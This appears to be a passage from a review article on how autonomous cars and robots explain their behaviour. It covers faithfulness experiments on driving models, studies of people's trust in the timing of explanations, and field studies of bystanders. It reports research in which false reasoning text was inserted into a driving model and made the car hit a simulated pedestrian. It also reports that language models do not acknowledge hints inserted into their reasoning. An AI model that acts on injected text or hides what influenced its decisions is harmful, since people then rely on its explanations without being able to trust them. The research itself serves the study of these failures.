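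In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about 50,000 samples of real driving. Each sample paired a human driver's path with reasons that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing that path, so the models were learning from rationalisations. The researchers then replaced the decision in one model's reasoning with an incompatible decision from a different scene and let the model finish its plan. Its driving score fell only slightly, from 92.56 to 92.39.

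A version of the driving model with no cameras and no reasoning scored 92.92. When the researchers withheld the data on the car's speed, past positions and route, the score fell to 54.56. The models had mostly learned to continue whatever the car was already doing. In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a car drifting left appeared to have been drifting right. In every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning fitted the real scene but its path followed the false history. For example, the path would turn right after the reasoning had correctly supported a left turn.

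A driving score doesn't capture changes that make a path neither better nor worse. Later studies measured how far the path itself moved.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the model ORION and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5, in the driving simulator CARLA. They first checked whether each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched what the car did. ORION's matched in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13 per cent when the car was approaching a stopped car in its lane, because the moving car had already slowed to a crawl while the model's text still called for braking. On this evidence, ORION looks like the more faithful model.

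The researchers then replaced the text. As a control, they put each model's own words through the same procedure, and the path stayed exactly the same. ORION's text affected its path, but the meaning of the text did not. The researchers took ORION's reasoning from a moment when the car had braked and inserted it throughout a drive along an empty road. This shortened the predicted path in 82 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. A handwritten instruction to accelerate made the car brake.

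Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. On the empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the predicted two-second path by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effects built up as the car drove. After six seconds with text about a stopped car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position.

This kind of faithfulness can be dangerous, because if the text controls what the car does, a mistake in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it used its own reasoning. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. With a stopped car blocking the lane, the false text had no effect.

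The effects on Alpamayo are probably upper bounds. Nvidia trained it on real driving, and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have weakened its vision and given the text more influence.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, avoided that problem by using recordings of real driving. They tested the same three models and a fourth, AutoVLA. Since a model may react to any new wording, they also gave it a paraphrase of its own reasoning and calculated

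effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift after the paraphrase.

For scale, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shifts, which for ORION come from a different set of recordings than for the other models.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path went the stated way, left or right |
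|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few scenes |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

ORION again responded to the presence of text but not to its meaning. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but a false decision moved the path by 0.64 metres. A test that used only deletion would have wrongly suggested that the text had no influence. The false decision still had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

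The last column shows that agreement between a model's text and its driving can be badly misleading. AutoVLA usually drove in the direction given in its text, yet deleting the text had a larger effect than rewriting the decision in it. The Alpamayo models responded more to a rewritten decision, but their text predicted their direction only about as well as chance. This measure may understate their agreement because it uses the side on which the path ends, and a car that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up to the right if the road bends that way.

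Manalu and colleagues also erased the supposed cause, such as a stopped truck named in a model's explanation, from the camera images and ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still there, which is encouraging. But the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, while the path stayed roughly the same.

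*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictory reasons had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path, but tested this in only one scene. Its main experiment asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about traffic, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 71 per cent correctly, compared with 46 per cent for guessing. Models' accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to their error in predicting the car's path (a correlation of −0.1). The questions concern causes in the street, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still steer for other reasons.

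Robot arms have been studied less. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers corrupted the reasoning of a model that handles objects. The model's actions depended on the object names in the text, but not on the order of the steps or the words about position. If such a robot said it was reaching for the cup on the left, a co-worker could have some trust that the word "cup" reflected a cause of its movement, but very little that "left" did.

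### Training models to act on their reasons

If reasons and actions often come apart, developers could train models to keep them together. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, start by defining what full faithfulness would require. Their model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then predicts a path. If every step depended only on the one before it, the probability of a particular text and path, given the images, would be

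P(description | images) × P(justification | description) × P(manoeuvre | justification) × P(path | manoeuvre).

In such a model, the images could affect the path only through the text. If someone overwrote "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever its cameras showed. In Alpamayo, though, the part that predicts the path also uses the images directly. It needs them because a car steered only by the words "turn right" would have no information about where the road went. For a practical system, it makes more sense to ask how much of the decision passes through the text.

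Testing directly whether an explanation reports the real cause would be impractical throughout training, so Foutter and colleagues reward the model for consistency instead. A second model makes five checks, including whether the description fits the images and whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. A faithful model would pass every check, but so could a model that chose its path in some other way and wrote a consistent explanation alongside it.

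On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the share of outputs that passed all five checks rose from 28 to 61 per cent after this training. Training only for an accurate path raised the share to 43 per cent, with a slightly smaller average path error (4.17 metres against 4.32).

The researchers then used an AI image editor to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The model's reasoning and path both responded properly to the hazard in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. This difference is too small to show that the training helped. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, which may partly explain why they all did badly.

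A sudden change in explanation could still warn a remote operator that something is wrong. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, then repeated each one with noise, fog, darkness or glare added to the images. When the explanation changed, the path shifted about five times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. This doesn't show that the explanation controlled the path, because bad images could have disturbed both.

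Comparing the reasoning text with the path is harder for a monitor, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). The text usually describes movement relative to other things, such as following the car in front, while the path is a list of coordinates. The monitor has to translate one into the other before it can find a contradiction.

### Reasoning traces in language models

Researchers developed many of these methods on language models that only produce text. In a typical planted-influence test, they add a hint to a question and check whether it changes the answer and whether the reasoning trace mentions it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which cues that never appeared in the reasoning shifted answers by up to 36 per cent. Manalu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues as a test of this kind. Its title, *Reasoning models don't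 always say what they think*, summarises its finding.

More recent work inserts the influence into the reasoning trace itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used questions to which three models almost always gave an answer containing a particular element, then inserted hints into their reasoning that steered them away from it. Two Qwen models went from including the element more than 99 per cent of the time to less than 15 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 was affected less, and still included the element in about 26 per cent of answers after an extreme hint and 44 per cent after a plausible one.

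These traces therefore influenced the outcome far more than the text did in most of the driving models. Yet, as the paper's title indicates, the models did not acknowledge the inserted text's influence. When someone asks a software agent afterwards why it acted, its explanation may likewise leave out something that shaped the action.

How often models leave out an influence may also depend on who trained them and on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) set out to compare families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because no earlier study had done so systematically. It hypothesized that models would be least likely to mention hints that appear in metadata or exploit the grading system. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if their reasoning is equally fluent.

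### Limits of the tests

A passed test covers only the cases the researchers tried. In the same simulator, false text made Alpamayo 1.5 drive into a pedestrian at the kerb but not into a stopped car. A company that had tested only one of these cases might have concluded that the text always controlled the car's braking, or that it never did. The delivery company would have to test its robot's reasoning on wet pavements with reflections before claiming that the reasoning was faithful there.

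Failing a test isn't conclusive either. Suppose a car's camera input and its written reasoning were each enough to make it brake. Changing the text alone makes no difference, because the cameras still detect the obstacle. The but-for test fails for the same reason when two causes are each sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a strong visual signal can hide the influence of the text, which is one reason they also used empty roads.

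The tests also require access to the model. Researchers could insert text into Alpamayo and ORION because the developers had published the models' weights. A bystander who hears a robot give a reason can't test it this way.

A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. On one simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck and did not finish the route in any of four trials. Its reasoning referred to speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished every time. The false reasoning was therefore a real cause of the car's stopping.

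The delivery robot's explanation that it swerved to avoid an obstacle could be faithful in the same way, if the robot swerved because it mistook a reflection for an obstacle.

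## Experiments on when to explain to passengers and co-workers

Most experiments with passengers and co-workers, who can't edit a machine's camera images to check whether its explanation is true, test how the explanation affects them and whether its timing matters. Typically, a simulated car or a robot does something unexpected, and participants then rate their trust in it, often on a scale from 1 to 7.

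### Before or after a car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in the driver's seat of a simulated car that drove itself throughout. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, in varying order, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as pulling over for a police car.

On one drive, the car explained nothing. On another, it explained each action seven seconds in advance, with messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it gave a similar message within a second after acting. On the fourth, it announced its next action and, seven seconds later, asked the person to approve or veto it.

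In the table, a larger F or χ² means that the four drives differed more relative to chance variation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the type of drive made no difference. Du and colleagues treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

| Measure | Overall test | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, rated from 1 to 7 | F(3, 93) = 4.81, p = 0.008 | Before beat none (p = 0.013), after (p = 0.018) and veto (p = 0.04) |
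| Trust, drives ranked from 1 to 4 | χ²(3) = 49.46, p < 0.001 | Before and veto each beat none and after |
| Preference for the car | F(3, 93) = 3.66, p = 0.027 | Before beat none (p = 0.013) and veto (p = 0.031) |
| Mental workload | F(3, 93) = 2.23, p = 0.09 | None |
| Anxiety | F(3, 93) = 0.53, p = 0.666 | None |

Only the early explanation raised trust. When the researchers averaged the trust ratings for the early and late explanations, the result was not significantly different from the silent drive (p = 0.482). The paper also concludes that people preferred the car that explained early to the one that explained late, but in the comparisons it reports, they significantly preferred the early explanation only to the silent drive and the drive with the veto.

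Participants rated the car that asked permission, which gave them a veto, as less intelligent than the one that only announced its actions (p = 0.041), perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, the veto did about as well as the early explanation. Their answers about trust differed depending on how the researchers asked.

The experiment doesn't isolate timing completely, because each type of drive had different events. The early explanations accompanied an oversized vehicle, a traffic jam and an approaching police car. One of the late explanations followed a lane change around a truck that had stopped abruptly, which might unsettle a passenger whatever the car says.

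A car can warn passengers seven seconds before it acts only if it has planned the action by then. The delivery robot's log records 0.4 seconds between detecting an object and steering away from it, too little time to say "obstacle ahead" first.

Du and colleagues compare their result with four earlier studies. Three, in which the car explained its actions in advance, all found some benefit, such as more trust or less anxiety. In the fourth, by Körber, Prasch and Bengler in 2018, a car asked its driver to take over and gave the reason afterwards. With the explanation, people felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeover, but their trust did not significantly increase.

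Du and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, but the studies also differed in how much driving the person had to do. Someone who has just had to intervene may understand the car better without having any reason to trust it more. For a passenger who wants to know what happened, better understanding would be enough, even without more trust.

### Timing mixed with content

Early explanations also did well in the experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues, whose robot collected screws and used assumption checks to detect problems in advance. They showed 186 people online videos in which the robot failed because the screw bin was empty, someone had moved the bin, or the tray for the screws was out of reach. Each person watched three videos, each with a different failure and a different kind of explanation. In two of the explanations, the robot spoke after failing, reporting either that it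 could not complete its task or which action had failed. In the third, it named the problem before attempting the action.

| | No detail, after | Failed action, after | Problem, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Identified the cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
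| Identified the cause: tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 | 49 | 127 |

The early explanation scored best on every measure, but it also gave more information about the cause. When the bin was empty, the robot that explained afterwards reported that it could not detect a screw, and 52 per cent of its viewers concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see. The robot that explained early reported that the bin was empty. The study did not include a robot that reported the empty bin after failing, so it cannot separate the effect of timing from that of content.

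The content of an explanation also affected how people judged its timing. The two late explanations came at the same point, but viewers rated the timing of the more detailed one as more appropriate (4.35 against 3.76). A participant who had heard only that the robot could not complete its task complained that it had stood still for quite a while and then given no explanation. People may be more willing to wait for a useful explanation.

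Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, kept the timing of explanations the same and varied only their content. They analysed 238 sets of responses from people who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its missions. Participants chose the cause of each failure from a list and rated their confidence, then did both again after reading the robot's explanation.

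When the robot had run low on power, for example, one explanation stated only that it could not follow its planned path. A second added the circumstances, namely that the robot had been working hard and was low on power. A third described its movements in order, from setting off to slowing down and stopping, without mentioning the battery. A fourth combined the movements with the circumstances. In a control condition, the robot only restated its goal.

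Only the two explanations that included the circumstances improved people's ability to identify the fault. Since a late explanation that names the cause can also improve understanding, much of the improvement in the screw experiment probably came from the early explanation's content rather than its timing.

The explanation that described the robot's movements but not the circumstances made people significantly more confident than the control did, while their accuracy fell slightly but not significantly. This explanation was close to a log written in sentences. A co-worker who reads that a robot set off, slowed down and stopped may feel well informed and still look for an obstruction when the battery is flat. All the participants were lay people, and Robb and colleagues add that expert operators might find the longer explanations too wordy.

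Speaking after a failure can improve people's ratings of a robot, even if the robot doesn't give a cause. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a real robot arm programmed to fail. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper. Afterwards it carried on in silence, apologised and said something might have gone wrong, or named the exact fault.

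People rated the robot higher on trust and intelligence when it acknowledged a failure, even if it could not identify what had failed. The benefit was clearest when the robot misplaced a piece or missed its grip. People also lost less trust when the same failure recurred than when the robot failed in a new way each time, perhaps because a familiar fault is easier to anticipate.

But when the robot named one of those two faults exactly, it also corrected its mistake, so the ratings don't show how much the explanation contributed. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) has a similar problem. In its online study, 162 people read about a household robot that could not carry out a request, for example because another family member had told it to keep the kitchen counter clear. Participants expressed more trust and satisfaction when the robot found an alternative and explained itself than when it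 did neither. No version of the robot found an alternative without explaining it, and the alternative alone, such as putting the groceries on the table, might have satisfied some participants.

### A robot that declines to help

A refusal may do different damage from a fault, because it makes people doubt whether the robot is on their side. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Robots Say No*, using a computer game in which 38 people fought fires in a building alongside a robot. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through the 20-minute game, when a player called the robot, it did not come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else out of the building, which the player could not see. Half the players got only the reply "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

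The game asked players at nine points how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Robot's reply | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust after the refusal, but trust recovered almost completely in the group that received it. By the end, trust differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.026). Measuring trust only once, straight after the refusal, would have shown almost no benefit.

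A longer questionnaire before and after the game gave weaker support. Trust scores fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the other. The two falls differ by only about half a point, on scores of around 70, though Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger one was statistically significant. "I'm busy" is also a rather rude reply to someone facing a fire, so a politer refusal without a reason might have reduced trust less.

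The robot's reason was true, but the players could not check it. A false reason that sounded just as good would probably have worked equally well, at least until someone found out. The study also had no group that received the reason later, so it shows how trust changes after an explanation but not when the robot should have given it.

### When to stay silent

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that always explains events immediately with one that varies when, and whether, it speaks. In the study, 41 people aged 19 to 30 rode as passengers in a virtual-reality car, and each experienced six kinds of event with both versions. The first version always spoke as soon as the event began. The second spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance, so the car did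 not have to judge the situation itself.

The two right-hand columns give average scores from 1 to 7, first for the version that always spoke and then for the selective one.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
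| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 6.05 / 6.07 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | 20 seconds later | 4.17 / 5.20 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20 seconds later | 4.05 / 5.00 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Overall, participants found the selective car much less disruptive (2.14 against 3.71 for interruption) and somewhat more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50), but less useful (3.71 against 4.51). Average trust was nearly the same (4.96 and 4.95). When participants rated each version again after completing all its drives, they still found the selective car less disruptive, but the difference in appropriateness was no longer significant.

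Waiting 20 seconds made the messages seem more appropriate without significantly reducing their usefulness. Du and colleagues found that late explanations didn't help, but their participants were sitting behind a steering wheel and had just experienced an unexplained manoeuvre. A passenger watching a video may not have noticed anything that needs explaining, and an update about the arrival time is still useful 20 seconds later.

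Passengers disagreed more about when the car should stay silent. Some saw no need for it to announce things they could see through the windscreen. Others took an announcement as evidence that the car had detected something. One wanted to hear about an emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Passengers who are watching the road can easily check such a message against what they see.

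The more people trusted driverless cars before the experiment, the more appropriate they tended to find the selective car compared with the other one (a correlation of 0.79). A company that tests a selective car only on people who already trust driverless cars may therefore underestimate how much other passengers miss the announcements.

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, gave passengers in real vehicles mixed-reality displays that added images to their view. The displays showed what the car had detected, what it was paying attention to, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the surroundings without increasing mental effort, even though the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. Here too, passengers could compare the display with the view outside. The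 researchers also found that a system could use estimated traffic risk to decide when to show explanations, particularly for passengers who feel overwhelmed.

Some researchers go further and recommend explaining mainly in critical moments. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, support this with the on-road study and with *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Shen, Yang and colleagues asked 18 people to watch 38 driving clips and rate how much each one needed an explanation.

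The evidence from the clips is thin. The need for an explanation correlated only weakly with near-crashes (0.18). Shen and colleagues also report that people agreed more about emergencies than about ordinary driving, but they base this on two clips: the one with the most agreement, which showed sudden braking, and the one with the least, which showed a car gradually speeding up. Across all the clips, individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 3 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and people with an aggressive driving style gave scores 18 per cent lower than cautious drivers.

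Because people's preferences differ so much, it is hard to train a car to explain at the right time. Shen and colleagues trained a model to predict from camera images when people would want an explanation. Its best score was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.54. Kim, Hwang and colleagues, in *TimelyTale*, have since assembled a dataset on when passengers want explanations.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) suggests that household robots explain themselves when their behaviour surprises people. Study participants who were asked about a kitchen-cleaning robot wanted explanations at those moments, and preferred short ones that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances behind its decision. But a robot can do this only if it can predict what will surprise someone, and it may not foresee surprise caused by a mistake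 it hasn't detected.

Asking people what they want may also lead designers to provide too much. *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, by Wang, reports a driving simulator study with 39 people. Drivers preferred to receive more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. Du and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Koo and others in which drivers were safest when the car announced both what it was about to do and why, and least safe when it announced only what it would do. According to Shen and colleagues, hearing both also increased negative feelings. The difference between what people prefer and what keeps them safe matters most for those who may have to take over, such as the remote operator of a delivery robot, because for them a slow reaction is worse than an irritating message.

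### Trust that matches reliability

Most of these experiments count higher trust as a success, but trust is useful only if it matches how reliable the machine is. People may get hurt if they trust an unreliable robot too much, or switch off a reliable one because they trust it too little.

Suppose people give a reliable robot 6 out of 7 for trust and an unreliable one 4. After both robots start explaining themselves, the scores are 6.5 and 5.5. Average trust has risen from 5 to 6, and a typical experiment would report that explanations work. But the gap between the robots has shrunk from 2 points to 1, so people are now worse at telling which one to rely on. To detect this, researchers have to vary the robot's reliability as well as its explanations, then calculate

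change in the gap = (reliable − unreliable, with explanations) − (reliable − unreliable, without).

A positive result means that explanations help people tell the robots apart. In this invented example, the result is 1 − 2 = −1.

The main experiments on timing did not make this comparison. Du and colleagues' car always acted reasonably. In the firefighting game, the robot behaved identically in both groups, so the 1.68-point difference in final trust came from the wording of one message. LeMasurier and colleagues' robot failed in every video, whatever explanation it gave. Some of the extra trust in the early version may have been deserved, because a robot that detects an empty bin in advance is more capable than one that doesn't, but we can't tell how much from the ratings.

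The explanations were also accurate, because the researchers had staged the events and knew the causes. A robot in use may give a fluent explanation unrelated to what caused its behaviour, as researchers found when they rewrote the driving models' reasoning. If a true explanation raises trust by making the robot seem competent, a false one could do the same. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a wrong explanation and measuring whether they notice.

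Robb and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people's confidence was justified, because they recorded both confidence and accuracy. LeMasurier and colleagues also asked viewers how confident they were about the cause of the failure. Viewers who had heard only that the robot could not complete its task rated their confidence at 5.21 out of 7 on average, although 41 to 76 per cent of them, depending on the failure, had not identified the cause.

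Participants' behaviour would be better evidence of trust than their ratings, but few of them could act on their trust. Du and colleagues told participants not to take the wheel, and the firefighting game forced players to use the robot for some fires. Webb and colleagues cite an exception, a 2015 study of a simulated emergency. The timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of a building, though following it was wise only if it was going the right way.

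### Seconds compared with days

The experiments also cover a very narrow range of times.

| Study | Timing of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 7 seconds before the action, or within 1 second after it |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | Before attempting an action, or after it failed |
| Hamid and colleagues | As the event began, or 20 seconds later |
| Kim, Yeo and colleagues | Constantly, or only in risky situations |
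| Webb and colleagues | During the refusal, with trust measured until the end of a 20-minute game |

None of these studies compares an explanation during operation with a report days later. Their "after" explanations still came during the ride or task, when people could remember what had happened and were about to deal with the same machine again. Even Du and colleagues' late explanation is concurrent in the terms used for the delivery robot, because the car gave it within a second of acting. The finding that explanations work better before an action than after it is therefore not evidence for or against the value of an investigator's report.

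A fair comparison would also need different measures for each explanation. A message seven seconds before a lane change prepares a passenger for the movement, so researchers can reasonably ask whether it made the ride less alarming. A report a week later can't do that, but it can include the results of a replay and correct the car's original message. For the report, researchers would have to ask whether people know the true cause, can use it to complain or claim compensation, and would ride again.

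Such an experiment could stage the same incident for four groups. One would get an explanation on the spot, another a report a week later, a third both, and the last neither. For some people in the third group, the report should contradict the machine's original explanation. A passenger who heard "obstacle ahead" during a swerve, and read a week later that there had been no obstacle, might reasonably trust the car less but trust the company more for admitting the error.

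## Field studies of bystanders

The people in the driving simulators and puzzle games had agreed to take part and knew roughly what to expect. The woman the delivery robot knocks down has no training and no contract with the company, which can't message her because she doesn't have its app. Normally she would be near the robot for only a few seconds. If she wonders that evening why it swerved, she can't ask it because it is somewhere else, and she may not know who runs it.

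An explanation meant for a bystander has to reach someone who is walking, thinking about something else and not obliged to pay attention. Field studies keep these conditions, which laboratory experiments remove by asking people to watch, but they give researchers less control over who sees what.

### What passers-by notice

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested a robot on a Sydney university campus that showed passers-by what it was unsure about. The robot was a white box on wheels, about 60 centimetres high, with an "on delivery" sign. It stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it, because reflections can confuse vision software, and flipped open a pair of lenses like those of binoculars. Anyone who bent down and looked in saw a picture with the puddle highlighted in colour, a description of the problem and a request for help, and could answer by speaking.

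In 15.5 hours at three places, passers-by helped the robot 29 times. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people walked past, or roughly 450 for each time the robot got help. Adding a flagpole that waved and pointed made little difference. A two-note beep made more people glance at the robot, but not many more came closer.

The message worked well for those who read it. In 27 of the 29 episodes, people looked through the lenses first, and most then checked the path and told the robot something like "Yes, it's safe to go". A few cleared the leaves away or pushed the robot forward.

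The researchers also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help. Another nine had realised but left it alone, mostly because it was someone else's property or because they thought it needed an expert. Some passers-by looked around for the person in charge. Yu and colleagues had hidden the message on purpose so that nobody would feel pressured to help. More people would probably have read it if it had been on an outside screen.

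In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà measured what people learn from a robot's explanations once they stop to look. They left a robot with a tablet in the entrance hall of a university building for four days. It tried to start conversations, choosing whom to greet by how clearly its camera had detected each person and how engaged that person seemed. When somebody came over and used the tablet, the tablet showed a photograph of the moment of the robot's last decision and an automatically generated explanation. The method for generating explanations resembles the same researchers' counterfactual search over behaviour trees.

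One group of participants learned only what the robot had decided, such as trying to get Person A to talk to it. A second group also got a reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot. A third group got the reason and a counterfactual, which told them whom the robot would have approached if Person A had been looking elsewhere. Everyone then had to predict what the robot would do if an imaginary person called Bob were also in the hall. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0.

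| Explanation | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 | 0.06 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

Giving the reason helped, but adding the counterfactual cancelled the benefit. Love and colleagues report that both differences were statistically significant in their regression models. But individual scores varied so much (a standard deviation of about 0.9) that simply comparing the average scores would not distinguish the groups, so the result needs to be replicated.

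The researchers suggest that the counterfactual may have given people too much to take in, or misled them into thinking that the robot would rather have talked to someone else. They measured neither confusion nor mental effort, so both ideas are guesses. If the effect is real, the kind of statement that an investigator most needs for testing a cause may hinder someone reading a screen in a hallway.

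These 92 people were also unusually willing bystanders, since each had chosen to walk up to the robot, agreed to take a test and read the instructions. The researchers collected no personal details, but they believe most were students aged 18 to 30 in scientific and technical subjects. An extra sentence that burdens them would probably burden a passing shopper more.

### Reasons that people make up for themselves

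When a robot gives no reason for its behaviour, people nearby often supply one. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) analyses recordings of visitors talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot, at a Paris science museum in 2022. In one scene, a visitor asked for a joke and the robot stayed silent. Two onlookers explained that it hadn't finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. The robot then told him that he could stop its dance by saying "stop dancing". When he said this, it replied that it couldn't stop because it was not dancing. Everyone laughed, and one onlooker decided that the robot was "trolling" the visitor.

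In another scene, the robot explained its name, a girl laughed, and the robot said "Excuse me?" The girl protested that she hadn't said anything. Her companions told her that the robot had introduced itself and she should do the same, so she gave it her name. But Pepper's software produces "excuse me" whenever the microphone picks up a sound in which it can't identify any words.

The companions' explanation taught the girl some manners, but it was a rationalisation in Arnold and colleagues' sense. Rudaz and Licoppe chose these scenes for close analysis, so the scenes don't show how often onlookers explain a robot's behaviour wrongly. Museum visitors may also be more generous to a robot than people whose way it is blocking.

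A robot's display can encourage the same sort of mistake. On the Sydney campus, two hidden researchers drove the robot and chose its replies, and no software was unsure about the puddle. Ten of the people interviewed said the robot's behavior made them trust it more, and only one trusted it less. Five thought that asking for help was part of its training, and one of them expected it to solve the same problem by itself next time. They could not have learned otherwise from the screen. Companies could produce the same effect with a display unconnected to what their software is doing.

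### Stopping, waiting and getting in the way

People on a pavement learn most of what they know about a robot from how it moves. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport. The robots rarely touched anyone, but people had trouble predicting what the robots would do.

In one scene, a robot stopped in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. Both groups stopped too, because they couldn't tell whether the robot was letting them pass or was stuck. After a few seconds they started walking around it. The robot then moved off towards the mother's new path, and she had to pull her child along to get past in time. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem. A person who stops in front of someone is usually giving way, so people read a robot's stop as an offer to let them pass even when it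 isn't one.

At a café, a robot headed for a gap between two people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stayed where it was, turned its steering wheel one way and then the other, and finally went around the other side. Outside the toilets, a robot cleaned back and forth through a group of waiting passengers, came between a couple and their bags, and stopped in front of the door. The people there could only stare at it because they had no way to make it move.

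The mother and the couple needed to know whether the robot was about to start again and in which direction, not why it had stopped. A robot that slowed down early and then clearly waited would have shown them this without speech. Brown and colleagues therefore argue for movement that people can predict and understand. At the café, the robot would also have needed to recognise the queue, because a robot that drives steadily through a queue is a nuisance even if its movement is predictable.

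The researchers selected scenes that showed such troubles, and most of the delays lasted only moments. The airport considered the robots a success. But cleaning staff had to step in when a robot got stuck, for example among passengers leaving a plane, and a pavement robot often has no staff beside it to help.

### Lights, displays and sounds on driverless vehicles

Engineers have proposed adding signals to a vehicle's movement, such as light strips, text displays, projected zebra crossings and animated eyes. Researchers call these external human–machine interfaces. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on them. Most concern cars and pedestrians, and only 28 deal with goods vehicles, which include trucks, vans and delivery robots.

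Some of these signals give the vehicle's state. For example, a light can show that it is driving itself. Others indicate what the vehicle intends to do, such as stop, or that it has detected someone. Still others instruct the pedestrian, for example with the word "Walk". The review lists intent, warnings, identification and state as the contents of messages, but not reasons.

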